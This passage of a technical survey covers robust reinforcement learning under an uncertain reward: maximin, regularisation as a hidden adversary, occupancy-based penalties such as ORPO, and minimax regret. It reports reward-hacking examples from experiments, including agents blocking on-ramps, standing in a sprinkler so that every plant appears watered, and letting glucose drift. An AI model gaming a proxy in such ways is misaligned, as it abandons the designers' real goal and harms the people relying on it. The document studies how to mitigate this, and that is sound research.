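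The method stops when the upper limit from step 2 meets the guarantee from step 3. In the three-policy example, suppose it begins with A and r1. The best policy for r1 is A, worth 12, and the worst reward for A is r2, under which A is worth 0, so the best possible guarantee lies between 0 and 12. Once r2 is on the adversary's list, the adversary plays it, and the best reply is C, which lowers the upper limit to 5. The planner then adds C to its list and plays it. The worst reward for C is r2, under which C is worth 5, so the guarantee is also 5 and the method stops without having added B.

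At worst, the lists grow until they contain every policy and every reward, so the method must finish. In practice it needed between 14 and 47 rounds on maps for the camera problem. On a map of 54 by 45 cells with 32 possible camera placements, solving the linear program directly took 57 seconds and the double oracle took 1.9. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements, the times rose to 8,713 and 18.3 seconds respectively, although the linear-program solver was running short of memory at that size. These times come from 2003 computers, but the reason for the advantage still holds. Step 2 is ordinary planning, for which there are fast specialised algorithms.

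This speed depends on assuming that the agent learns nothing about the reward as it acts. If the robot could detect cameras, a good plan might include checking a corridor before using it, and the planning problem would become much harder. Designers who deploy a policy and never see the true reward lose nothing by making this assumption.

### Independent errors and shared budgets

A box allows every reward to be at its lower bound at once. Such a set is rectangular, meaning that the reward in one place can take any of its values regardless of the rewards elsewhere. Some rectangular sets treat every state-action pair independently, while others treat the states independently but link the actions within each state. In a coupled set, errors in different states constrain one another, for example because they share a budget. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*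 (2026) uses a coupled set of reward functions that all correlate with the proxy to a given degree.

The simplest coupled set is a ball of radius δ around the proxy r₀. It contains every reward r₀ + e whose error e has a p-norm of at most δ. The 2-norm is ordinary length, the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute errors, and the ∞-norm is the largest single error. By Hölder's inequality, e·f can fall to −δ‖f‖_q and no lower, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The worst-case value is therefore

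r₀·f − δ‖f‖_q

The q-norm is called the dual norm of the p-norm. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, also work out which reward is the worst one. The adversary lowers r₀(s, a) by

δ · (f(s, a)/‖f‖_q)^(q−1)

so it takes most from the state-action pairs that the policy visits most.

If the agent with one state, two actions and γ = 0.95 has a proxy reward of 1 for the first action and 0.9 for the second, always choosing the first gives f = (20, 0) and a proxy value of 20. An even split gives f = (10, 10) and a proxy value of 19. With p = 2 and δ = 0.5, the penalties are half the lengths of these vectors, 10 and about 7.1, so the worst-case values are 10 and about 11.9. The policy with the highest worst-case value takes the first action about 57% of the time. Spreading behaviour across actions protects the agent because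 an error in any one reward then affects only part of what it does.

The penalty depends on the choice of norm. With p = 1, it is δ times the largest entry of f, because the adversary puts all the error on the most visited pair. With p = ∞, the reward of every pair can be wrong by up to δ independently, and the penalty is δ times the sum of the frequencies. In a discounted MDP that sum is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the penalty lowers the guarantee, but the maximin policy is still the one that was best under the proxy.

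Gadot and colleagues compare the penalties for different kinds of set. In the table below, f(s) is the total frequency of state s, π(s) is the list of action probabilities in that state, and the norms are dual norms.

| Kind of set | Limit on the error | Amount subtracted from the proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular by state and action | δ(s, a) for each pair | Σ δ(s, a)·f(s, a) |
| Rectangular by state | δ(s) for each state | Σ δ(s)·f(s)·‖π(s)‖ |
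| Coupled | δ for the whole reward function | δ·‖f‖ |

Researchers have favoured rectangular sets because dynamic programming can then find the worst case one state at a time. The same recursion still converges on a coupled set, but it gives the answer for the smallest state-rectangular set that contains the coupled one. That rectangular set can be far larger. With 100 states and a shared budget of δ in the 2-norm, it allows an error of size δ in every state at once, for a total error of 10δ in the same norm. In Gadot and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, a planner that ignores reward errors may drive to the wrong destination, and one that uses a rectangular set may never approach the right one.

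Ensembles of reward models raise the same issue. One common rule, which Hahami and colleagues list as worst-case optimisation, gives each response the lowest score from any model in the ensemble. Suppose a policy responds to two equally common prompts, and one model scores the responses 8 and 2 while the other scores them 2 and 8. The policy averages 5 under either model, so maximin over the two models gives it 5. The per-response rule gives it 2, because it takes the lower score for each response, even though neither model scores both responses 2.

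Finding the maximin policy for a ball is harder than evaluating a given policy. Changing the policy in one state alters the visit frequencies, and therefore the penalty, in all the others, so the policy cannot be improved one state at a time. Gadot and colleagues instead take gradient steps on the whole policy. They prove that, for p strictly between 1 and ∞, the gap between the policy's guarantee and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps.

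In a small test, they drew 1,000 reward functions with correlated errors and averaged each policy's value over the worst 5%. The coupled set gave better results than the state-rectangular one and was less sensitive to the choice of radius. They then tried two standard control tasks, a car climbing a hill and a four-legged robot, each with a penalised zone whose extent changed at test time. Their method did better than ordinary training when the zone changed a lot. It also beat training on randomly varied rewards, although it had seen only the original reward. But it sometimes did better under the original reward too, so part of the gain may come from easier learning rather than robustness.

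### Regularisers as hidden adversaries

Many training algorithms already include a regulariser, a term in the objective that depends on the policy itself. The most common is an entropy bonus, which favours policies with some randomness in their actions. Researchers introduced it mainly to encourage exploration, but it also makes policies robust to errors in the reward.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved this for any convex penalty Ω on the occupancy measure:

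max over f of ( r·f − Ω(f) ) = min over r′ of ( best achievable value under r′ + price of moving from r to r′ )

On the right-hand side, an adversary looks for a reward r′ under which even the best policy does badly, but incurs a penalty that grows as r′ moves away from r. The form of Ω determines this penalty. The regularised policy is also optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the reward the adversary chooses.

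The equivalence makes it possible to solve robust problems with much less computation. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) extends it to uncertain transitions and times both approaches on a 5 × 5 grid with errors in the rewards and transitions. Evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with a regulariser and 54.8 seconds with a standard robust algorithm, which solved a minimisation problem numerically at every step. Both gave the same values. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with the regulariser and roughly 100 seconds with the robust algorithm.

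Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe exactly which rewards a regulariser protects against. For a penalty of β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π₀, the adversary may lower the reward of each action a by an amount Δ(a), provided that in every state

Σ π₀(a)·exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1

For any reward in this set, the policy earns at least the value of its regularised objective under the original reward. The worst reward in the set for a policy π is the original reward minus Δ(a) = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)). This lowers the reward of actions that π takes more often than π₀ does, and raises the reward of actions that π takes less often.

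Suppose two actions have proxy rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, the reference policy picks them equally often, and β = 1. The optimal regularised policy picks the first action 57% of the time. The adversary lowers the first reward by 0.14 and raises the second by 0.16. Both actions are then worth 0.96, so the agent can't gain by changing how often it picks each one, and 0.96 is its guaranteed reward. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world with a reward pill and some water. Next to the goal, the adversary made the step towards it less attractive and the steps towards the water more attractive.

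This protection is more limited than the word "robust" may suggest. Every term in the sum is positive, so the adversary can never lower an action's reward by more than β log(1/π₀(a)), which is 0.69 in the example. It also cannot lower the rewards of all the actions in a state together. β and the reference policy determine these limits, and neither measures how wrong the proxy might be. A designer who sets β to keep training stable gets some robustness, but has no reason to think that the true reward lies in the protected set.

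In the other direction, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of rewards there is a single reward function whose entropy-regularised policy is a maximin policy for the set. This result is less useful because the proof uses log π*(a|s) as the reward, where π* is a maximin policy, so one has to solve the maximin problem before writing down the reward.

### Training against an explicit adversary

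When the policy is a neural network, the linear program can't be written out. The usual substitute alternates between gradient steps that make the reward worse for the current policy and gradient steps that improve the policy against that reward. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse this procedure for a wider class of problems, in which the adversary chooses among utility functions of f that need not be linear. Maximin over rewards is the special case where these functions are linear.

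Reinforcement learning with safety limits is another special case, in which the adversary chooses a penalty for exceeding each limit. If a policy exceeds a limit, the adversary applies the largest penalty allowed. When that maximum is large enough, the best policy stays within the limits. If each utility is strongly concave in the adversary's choice, the alternating procedure approaches a point where small changes to the policy no longer help. This guarantee is weaker than the linear program's, because a larger change might still produce a better policy.

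An adversary that searches by gradient steps can also take many steps that change the reward without affecting behaviour. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to potential-based shaping, a well-known way to change a reward without changing which policy is best. It assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. In the discounted sum, all the Φ terms cancel except the starting state's, so every policy's value changes by −Φ(start) and their ranking stays the same.

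Their smallest example has a starting state with two actions that lead to the same second state. Each action's reward can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the uncertainty set is a square, but only the difference between the two rewards affects which action is better. When gradients are estimated from a limited number of trials, noise pushes the adversary along the diagonal lines on which this difference is constant, which would not happen with exact gradients.

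The proposed remedy keeps one representative from each group of equivalent rewards and lets the adversary search only among these. Liu and colleagues prove that this leaves every policy's worst-case value unchanged, under the convention that shaping adds nothing to the value of the starting state. A cautious planner needs this convention because it keeps the zero of each reward fixed. Without it, maximin in the two-action example always picks the second action if the second reward is fixed at zero, but randomises evenly if the two rewards are centred around zero.

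They tested the method in MiniGrid, a simple grid environment, where an agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. The uncertainty set was a ball in the 2-norm. The ordinary version and the version with representatives both improved quickly at first. The ordinary version then levelled off, while a substantial share of the adversary's movement still went into changes that affected no ranking. With the representatives, that share was close to zero and the worst-case return rose substantially higher.

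On eight larger benchmarks, including simulated robots and Atari games, the method raised the average return by 18% with an entropy regulariser and by 39% with a KL regulariser. These figures are weaker evidence for the explanation because they measure return under the original reward, and because training used a regulariser instead of an explicit adversary, so there were no adversary steps to waste. Shaping does not change which policy is optimal for a regularised objective either, so the gains must come from easier learning. In a test with altered rewards on a simulated walking robot, the method raised the return from −260 to −188, which was still poor, and the return fell steadily as the researchers restored the shaping component they had removed.

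### When doing nothing wins

The most common complaint about maximin is that it can lead to inactivity. Suppose a robot can do any of ten jobs, each worth between −1 and 3, or stay idle for a value of 0. If the values vary independently, every job has a worst case of −1, so the robot stays idle even though each job is probably worth doing.

Guarding against the worst case can favour doing nothing outside toy problems too. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) examines how to choose an action from noisy estimates. Treating the estimates as exact makes the worst-case loss unbounded, and under weak conditions doing nothing is the only rule that minimises worst-case loss. The paper calls this "arguably too cautious" but recommends inactivity as a benchmark for other rules. In some of its cases, doing nothing is also the only rule that minimises worst-case regret, so switching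 to regret does not always help.

Defenders of maximin reply that the problem is the choice of reward set. The robot stays idle because its set includes a reward under which all ten jobs do harm. If the designers consider that impossible, they should exclude it. Suppose they are confident that at most two of the jobs are worth −1 and that the rest are worth 3. Doing all ten then guarantees 8 × 3 − 2 = 22, so under maximin the robot does them. If the designers cannot exclude the bad case, staying idle may be the right decision, but only if inactivity is safe. The value assigned to inactivity can also decide the outcome. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) shows this for treatment decisions, where the choice of utility can determine whether maximin compares policies with never treating or with always treating.

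One can also use probabilities to trim the set. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) selects models of the world, from most to least probable, until they cover a chosen share of its belief, say 95%, and then maximises reward under the worst of them. This limits the agent's caution, but unlike maximin it requires probabilities, and like the percentile criterion it ignores the possibilities left out.

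Choosing a better set of rewards does less to address Wang and colleagues' objection that worst-case value is not always the right benchmark. In the three-policy example, maximin would still choose C if A were worth 1,000 under r1 instead of 12, no matter how good the designers' reasons were for keeping both rewards in the set.

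## Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers who distrust their proxy reward often have a policy they trust, such as a model of ordinary human driving, an insulin controller that clinicians have tuned, or a language model before reinforcement learning. This reference policy is rarely optimal, but its behaviour is known, and the designers can check how accurately the proxy scores that behaviour. The third approach to an uncertain reward assumes that the proxy is reliable in situations the reference policy has encountered and may be wrong elsewhere, so it limits how far training moves the agent from that policy.

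Language model training already does this by penalizing KL divergence from the original model. That penalty began as a rule of thumb. Recent work derives a penalty from an explicit assumption about how the proxy reward relates to the true reward, and the resulting penalty uses a different measure of distance.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The usual descriptions of reward hacking, such as that of Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), do not specify how badly a policy must perform to count as reward hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a testable definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

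Let f₀ be the occupancy measure of the reference policy, multiplied by 1 − γ so that the frequencies add up to one, and let f be the same for the trained policy. Standardise the proxy by subtracting its average under f₀ and dividing by its standard deviation under f₀, and call the result p. Do the same to the true reward and call it t. The proxy has correlation r with the true reward if

Σ f₀(s, a)·p(s, a)·t(s, a) = r

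with r above zero. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits and weighted by how often it visits them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy. The threshold is a practical one, because designers who end up below it would have done better to keep the policy they had.

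In a traffic simulation, for instance, autonomous cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The proxy rewards high average speed, and the true reward penalises long commutes. Under human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp permanently, so the correlation observed under human driving didn't cover that behaviour.

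### A penalty for leaving familiar ground

The assumption of a known correlation leads to a bound on the damage. Laidlaw and colleagues measure drift by the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

χ² = Σ (f − f₀)²/f₀

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving visits from f₀ to f changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under f₀ times √χ². They apply this to p − r·t, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, whose variance under f₀ is 1 − r². Write G for the policy's gain over the reference policy in proxy value and T for its gain in true value, both in standard deviations. Then G − r·T is at most √(1 − r²)·√χ², and rearranging gives

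T ≥ (1/r)·(G − √(1 − r²)·√χ²)

Nobody can measure T, but the designers can estimate everything on the right-hand side once they have chosen a value for r. Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) maximises the expression in brackets. The penalty is zero for a perfect proxy (r = 1) and grows as the correlation weakens.

For large problems, the occupancy measures have no formula, so ORPO estimates their ratio, f/f₀, with a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the trained policy's visits from the reference policy's. The discriminator's output approximates the logarithm of f/f₀. Training then lowers the reward of each state-action pair by an amount proportional to f/f₀, so the penalty is large for pairs that the policy visits far more often than the reference policy did.

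ORPO compares where policies end up, whereas the usual penalty for language models compares which actions they choose in each state. Small differences in action can add up. Suppose an agent starts in a safe region that it can't re-enter once it has left, and γ = 0.99. A reference policy that leaves with a probability of 0.01% per step spends about 1% of its discounted time outside. A policy that leaves with a probability of 1% per step spends about half its discounted time there, although its action probabilities differ by less than one percentage point. In a simulation of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy but let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost every penalty on action probabilities fails to give a general lower bound on the gain in true value.

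The two comparisons are the same for a language model that writes a single response, because the prompt does not depend on the policy. They differ when the model acts over many turns or uses tools, because its earlier actions affect its later inputs.

The other difference is that the penalty uses chi-squared instead of KL divergence. If the reference policy visits some pair once in 10,000 steps and the trained policy visits it once in ten, that pair contributes 0.1 × log(1,000), about 0.7, to the KL divergence, and 0.1²/0.0001 = 100 to the sum of f²/f₀ that determines χ². The penalty takes the square root of χ², but it is still far more sensitive than KL divergence to a policy that concentrates on pairs the reference policy rarely visits.

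### How ORPO performed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on five tasks for which they had both a proxy and a stand-in for the true reward. Besides traffic, these were:

- setting the level of lockdown in a simulated pandemic, with a proxy that leaves out political cost;
- giving insulin to a simulated patient, with a proxy that rewards saving money and a true reward based on health;
- watering tomatoes in a small grid world, with a proxy that also rewards standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant appears watered;
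- writing responses with a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered the true return below the reference policy's. The table gives the median true return over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

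| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as actions |
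| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not run |

The clearest result is for glucose. Penalties on actions prevented the disaster but did not improve on the reference policy, while the occupancy penalty performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. The evidence that chi-squared works better than KL is weaker. For glucose, a KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9, slightly worse than the −47.6 for chi-squared, and the best result in the pandemic task, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on how often the policy visits each state.

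The researchers picked the penalty strength that gave the highest true return, which designers cannot do without access to the true reward. But occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths than action penalties, so a designer who has to guess is more likely to pick a strength that works.

### The exact worst case

ORPO's bound holds for every reward with correlation r, but it is usually too pessimistic because the Cauchy–Schwarz step allows for errors that no such reward could produce. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead treats all rewards with correlation r as the uncertainty set and uses Lagrange multipliers to find the worst one for a given policy. A shorter geometric argument confirms the result.

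Any standardised true reward with correlation r has the form

t = r·p + √(1 − r²)·u

where u is unknown but has mean 0 and variance 1 under f₀ and is uncorrelated with p. The policy's gain in true value is therefore r·G plus √(1 − r²) times the average of u under f. The adversary controls only u.

Now treat functions of state and action as vectors, with length equal to standard deviation under f₀, so that uncorrelated functions are perpendicular. The function f/f₀ − 1 describes how the policy has shifted its visits, and its length is √χ². Its component along p is G. By Pythagoras, the remaining component, perpendicular to p, has length √(χ² − G²). Since u is also perpendicular to p and has length 1, the most harmful choice points directly against this remaining component, and the guaranteed gain is

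r·G − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G²)

To write the same result in terms of angles, let θ be the angle between the policy's shift and the proxy, so cos θ = G/√χ², and let α be the angle between the proxy and the true reward, so cos α = r. The guaranteed gain is then √χ²·cos(θ + α), because the adversary tilts the true reward as far from the policy's shift as the correlation allows. The policy is certain to beat the reference policy only if θ + α is less than 90°. With r = 0.8, α is about 37°, so the shift can be up to about 53° from the proxy. With r = 0.3, the limit falls to about 17°.

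This uncertainty set also avoids a problem with other cautious planners, whose choices depend on where each candidate reward has its zero. Every candidate in this set has the same average and standard deviation under the reference policy, so the reference policy's value serves as the zero and the spread of rewards over its visits serves as the unit. Liu, Sun and Zheng show that changing the shared average or standard deviation only shifts or rescales every policy's guarantee in the same way. If the standard deviation could vary between candidates, the adversary could double any loss by doubling the reward.

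### Four pairs and two policies

Suppose r = 0.8 and there are four state-action pairs, which the reference policy visits equally often. Their proxy scores are −1, −1, 1 and 1, which already have mean 0 and variance 1. One policy divides its visits equally between the two pairs that score 1. Another visits only one of them.

| Policy | Proxy gain G | χ² | Guaranteed gain | ORPO's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
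| Both good pairs | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| One good pair | 1 | 3 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The two policies have the same proxy reward but very different worst-case true rewards. Because u has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with the proxy, its values on the two good pairs must cancel. A policy that visits both equally therefore earns exactly 0.8 under every reward in the set. For the policy that relies on one pair, the worst u is −√2 on that pair and √2 on the other good one. The true reward is then about −0.05 on the pair it relies on and 1.65 on the other.

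ORPO subtracts 0.6 from the score of the policy that visits both pairs, although the unknown part of the reward cannot lower that policy's return. The chi-squared divergence counts all movement away from the reference policy, including movement in the direction of the proxy, where the proxy is informative. Subtracting G² removes the contribution from movement in that direction. More generally, the unknown part of the reward cannot lower the return of any policy whose visits have the form f₀·(1 + c·p), for some positive c.

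A little algebra shows that the exact guarantee and ORPO's bound are positive for the same policies, so both identify the same policies as certain to beat the reference policy, but they can rank those policies differently. In a larger problem with r = 0.8, ORPO's objective is 0.42 for a policy with a proxy gain of 1.2 and χ² = 1.69, and 0.40 for a policy with a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1. The exact guarantees are 0.66 for the first policy and 0.80 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

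### Testing the max-min policy

Liu, Sun and Zheng trained policies to maximise the exact guarantee on the same five tasks. They also trained the discriminator for longer than the original ORPO did, because an undertrained discriminator fails to detect some of the places where the policy has departed from the trusted policy. To separate the effect of the objective from that of the discriminator, they ran ORPO both in its original form and with the longer training. The longer training increased the running time from 5 hours to 10 for traffic and from 7 hours to 37 for glucose. They set r separately for each task because nobody has a principled way to choose it.

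Under the worst reward in the set, the gains over the reference policy were as follows, in standard deviations:

| Task | r | ORPO | ORPO, longer discriminator training | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 | −1.84 | not needed | −0.10 |

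Max-min did best on every task except the tomato grid, often by a very large margin, and better discriminator training accounts for only part of the improvement. But every score in the table is negative, and the reference policy would score zero, so the reference policy is better than all the trained policies by the criterion that max-min training tries to maximise. A perfect optimiser could not have ended below zero, because it could have returned the reference policy. These trained policies therefore have no guarantee against reward hacking.

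The very large losses come from rare events. A correlation constrains the reward of a pair only in proportion to how often the reference policy visits it. If the policy visits a pair once in a million steps, the adversary can set that pair's reward almost 1,000 standard deviations below average without exceeding a variance of 1. A policy that spends a tenth of its time there then loses about 100 standard deviations. No plausible traffic rule or health measure behaves like this, so a loss of five million means that designers can learn almost nothing from the correlation about what the policy does. It is not a forecast of harm. The figures also depend on the discriminator's estimates of very large ratios, which are hard to make accurate. Liu, Sun and Zheng's upper limit on the average error in these ratios falls with the fourth root of the number of samples, so making the limit ten times smaller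 takes 10,000 times as much data.

The results look much better under the true reward. Returns are in their original units. The reference policies' returns differ from those in the earlier experiments, so only comparisons within this table are meaningful.

| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, longer discriminator training | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
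| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | not needed | 16.32 |

Max-min beat the reference policy on all five tasks. Its true return was somewhat lower than the original ORPO's on the traffic, tomato and language model tasks, and higher on the pandemic and glucose tasks. In the pandemic task, ORPO raised the proxy return from −12.01 to −10.61 while the true return fell from −12.01 to −12.84, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. In their own experiments, the same kind of penalty improved the true return on this task, so the outcome depends on the settings.

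The traffic results show most clearly how poorly proxy return predicts true return. Max-min reached a slightly higher proxy return than ORPO, 1,547 against 1,543, but a lower true return. Its caution came from pursuing the proxy in ways that stayed closer to what the reference policy had already done, rather than from ignoring it.

For the language model, the researchers added an ensemble of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and used their average score as the reward. The policy trained on this ensemble had the highest proxy return, −0.17, compared with −0.21 for max-min, −0.23 for ORPO and −0.29 for the reference policy. But its true return rose the least, from 15.97 to 16.12, and its worst-case return was lower than that of max-min. Averaging cannot remove the errors that such similar models share. An ensemble can also be combined with a limit on drift by using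 the ensemble's average as the proxy for max-min training.

### Rewards built from known features

In a variant of the method, Liu, Sun and Zheng rule out absurd rewards by restricting their form. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features that the designers can list, with unknown, non-negative weights. For traffic, the features in the proxy are speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. The adversary can change only the weights, so it can no longer single out one rare situation for a catastrophic penalty. It must still keep the correlation with the proxy at r. The worst reward has no simple formula in this version, so a numerical solver finds the weights at each step of training.

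The restriction makes a positive guarantee possible. In the last column of the table, the adversary instead has the features of the true reward, which include commute time for traffic and political cost for the pandemic.

| Task and training | Worst case, proxy's features | Worst case, true reward's features |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| Traffic, max-min | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Traffic, linear max-min | 0.20 | −0.12 |
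| Pandemic, ORPO | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Pandemic, max-min | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Pandemic, linear max-min | 0.65 | −0.17 |

Linear max-min is the only method with a worst case above the reference policy's value, but it loses that advantage on both tasks when the list of features is wrong. Max-min without the restriction is unaffected because it doesn't use the list. Linear max-min still had good true returns, with −675 for traffic and −9.90 for the pandemic. The pandemic return was the best of any method compared.

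The adversary's weights can also help designers find weak points in a proxy. When the adversary could use political cost, it gave this feature a large weight against the policies trained with ORPO and linear max-min, and none against the max-min policy. Seeing this, a designer might notice that the proxy omitted political cost. But someone must first include the feature among those the adversary can use. The researchers did not try this for glucose, because choosing among the simulator's many health measures would have required medical knowledge.

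Worst cases are a harsh way to compare policies, so Liu, Sun and Zheng also drew 1,000 random weightings of the true reward's features at each of several levels of correlation. For traffic and the pandemic, max-min had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. The reference policy had the lowest average return at every level, but a designer who looked only at worst cases would have kept it, because its worst case in the earlier test was better than that of any trained policy.

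### Where the reference policy has never been

If the reference policy never visits a state-action pair, that pair has no effect on the correlation, so the true reward there can be anything. χ² is infinite for any policy that goes there, and neither Laidlaw and colleagues' bound nor the exact guarantee applies. The worst-case figures above leave such pairs out, and the researchers report separately how much time each policy spends on them. For traffic, the share of time was about 0.04% for ORPO, half that with longer discriminator training, and zero for both max-min versions.

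Those shares are only as reliable as the method of detecting unfamiliar pairs. In tasks with continuous states, the researchers counted a pair as unfamiliar when the discriminator's output diverged to infinity. They found no such pairs for any policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks, and suspect the discriminator may have missed them.

The tomato grid is small enough to count visits directly. Max-min had a slightly worse worst case there than ORPO with longer discriminator training (−1.37 against −1.09), but spent only a third as much time on unfamiliar pairs (about 1 step in 100,000 against 3). Including these pairs in the worst case requires an assumption about how bad they could be, which the data cannot supply. Max-min then has the better worst case only if an unfamiliar pair can be worth about 13,500 standard deviations less than the average.

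Language models technically avoid the problem because they give every possible response some probability, but this helps little in practice. The adversary is nearly as free to choose the reward for a response that the original model would produce once in a billion attempts as for one it would never produce.

A limit on drift can miss improvements, just as the cautious robot does when it avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold. Laidlaw and colleagues note that their bound cannot guarantee an improvement that requires doing something the reference policy never does. They also prove that, for any r between 0 and 1, there are problems where some policy improves both the proxy and the true value without visiting anything new, yet the bound is never positive.

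How much true reward is lost by staying close to the reference policy depends on how good that policy is. If its true value is already close to the best possible, any policy guaranteed to improve on it is at least as close. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, the best penalised policies for traffic and glucose achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the best penalised policy improved the score from −12.26 to −10.24, about a fifth of the possible improvement to −2.65.

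## Minimising worst-case regret

Maximin maximises the least a policy might earn, while minimax regret minimises the largest gap, across the candidate rewards, between what the policy earns and what the best policy for that reward would earn. A policy that earns little under some reward has low regret there if every other policy would also have earned little.

### The definition in three stages

Regan and Boutilier define the criterion in three stages. The first is a policy's regret under a single reward r, with g ranging over its rivals:

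regret(f, r) = max over g of (r·g − r·f)

The second is the policy's maximum regret over the uncertainty set:

MR(f) = max over r in R of regret(f, r)

The third is the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve:

MMR = min over f of MR(f)

The definition describes a game in which the designers choose a policy f, and an adversary then chooses a reward r and a rival policy g to make the gap as large as possible. In the running example, A is worth 12 under r1 and 0 under r2, B is worth 8 and 4, and C is worth 5 and 5. If the designers choose B, the adversary chooses r1 and A, which beats B by 4. A maximin adversary would choose r2 because B earns least there, even though C, the best policy under r2, beats B by only 1.

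These ideas also apply outside MDPs. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, state the same definition for any set of decisions and any set of possible utility functions. They apply it to games whose players don't know one another's preferences, and consider minimising worst-case regret the most natural criterion when players have no probabilities for those preferences.

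### What the criterion guarantees

If a policy has maximum regret δ, no policy beats it by more than δ under any reward in R. In the example, the best mixture is 3/8 A and 5/8 B, and its δ is 2.5.

The guarantee weakens gradually if the true reward lies slightly outside R, differing from some member of R by at most ε for each state-action pair. The error can raise the rival's value by at most ε/(1 − γ) and lower the chosen policy's value by at most the same amount, so the regret is at most δ + 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the bound grows by 4 points, more than the original guarantee in the example, so small errors can still matter when the agent acts for a long time.

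Maximin does not limit regret in this way. In the earlier variation with A worth 1,000 under r1, the maximin choice, C, has a regret of 995. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows something similar for ordinary prediction, where the mix of cases a trained model will face is unknown. Minimising the worst-case error doesn't guarantee low regret on every possible mix, but minimising the maximum regret does, under suitable conditions.

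The usual argument for minimax regret, made by Regan and Boutilier, is that it penalises a policy under a reward only if some other policy would have earned more under that same reward. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, illustrate this with a disaster in which every option does badly. A planner who minimises worst-case cost will choose the option that does best in the disaster, even if the options barely differ there and differ a great deal everywhere else. Under minimax regret, a scenario influences the choice only to the extent that the options differ in it.

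The two criteria agree if the best achievable value is the same number K under every reward in R. Regret is then K − r·f, so minimising its maximum is the same as maximising the lowest r·f. The criteria can disagree only when the best achievable value differs between rewards, as in the example, where it is 12 under r1 and 5 otherwise.

### Savage's suggestion

The criterion comes from statistics. In 1950 Abraham Wald published a book on statistical decisions, in which a statistician who has no probabilities for the possible states of the world picks the procedure with the smallest worst-case loss. Leonard Savage reviewed the book in 1951 and objected to counting loss as negative income, which makes Wald's rule equivalent to maximin. He called that version "ultra-pessimistic" and proposed measuring loss as the shortfall from the best income achievable in each state.

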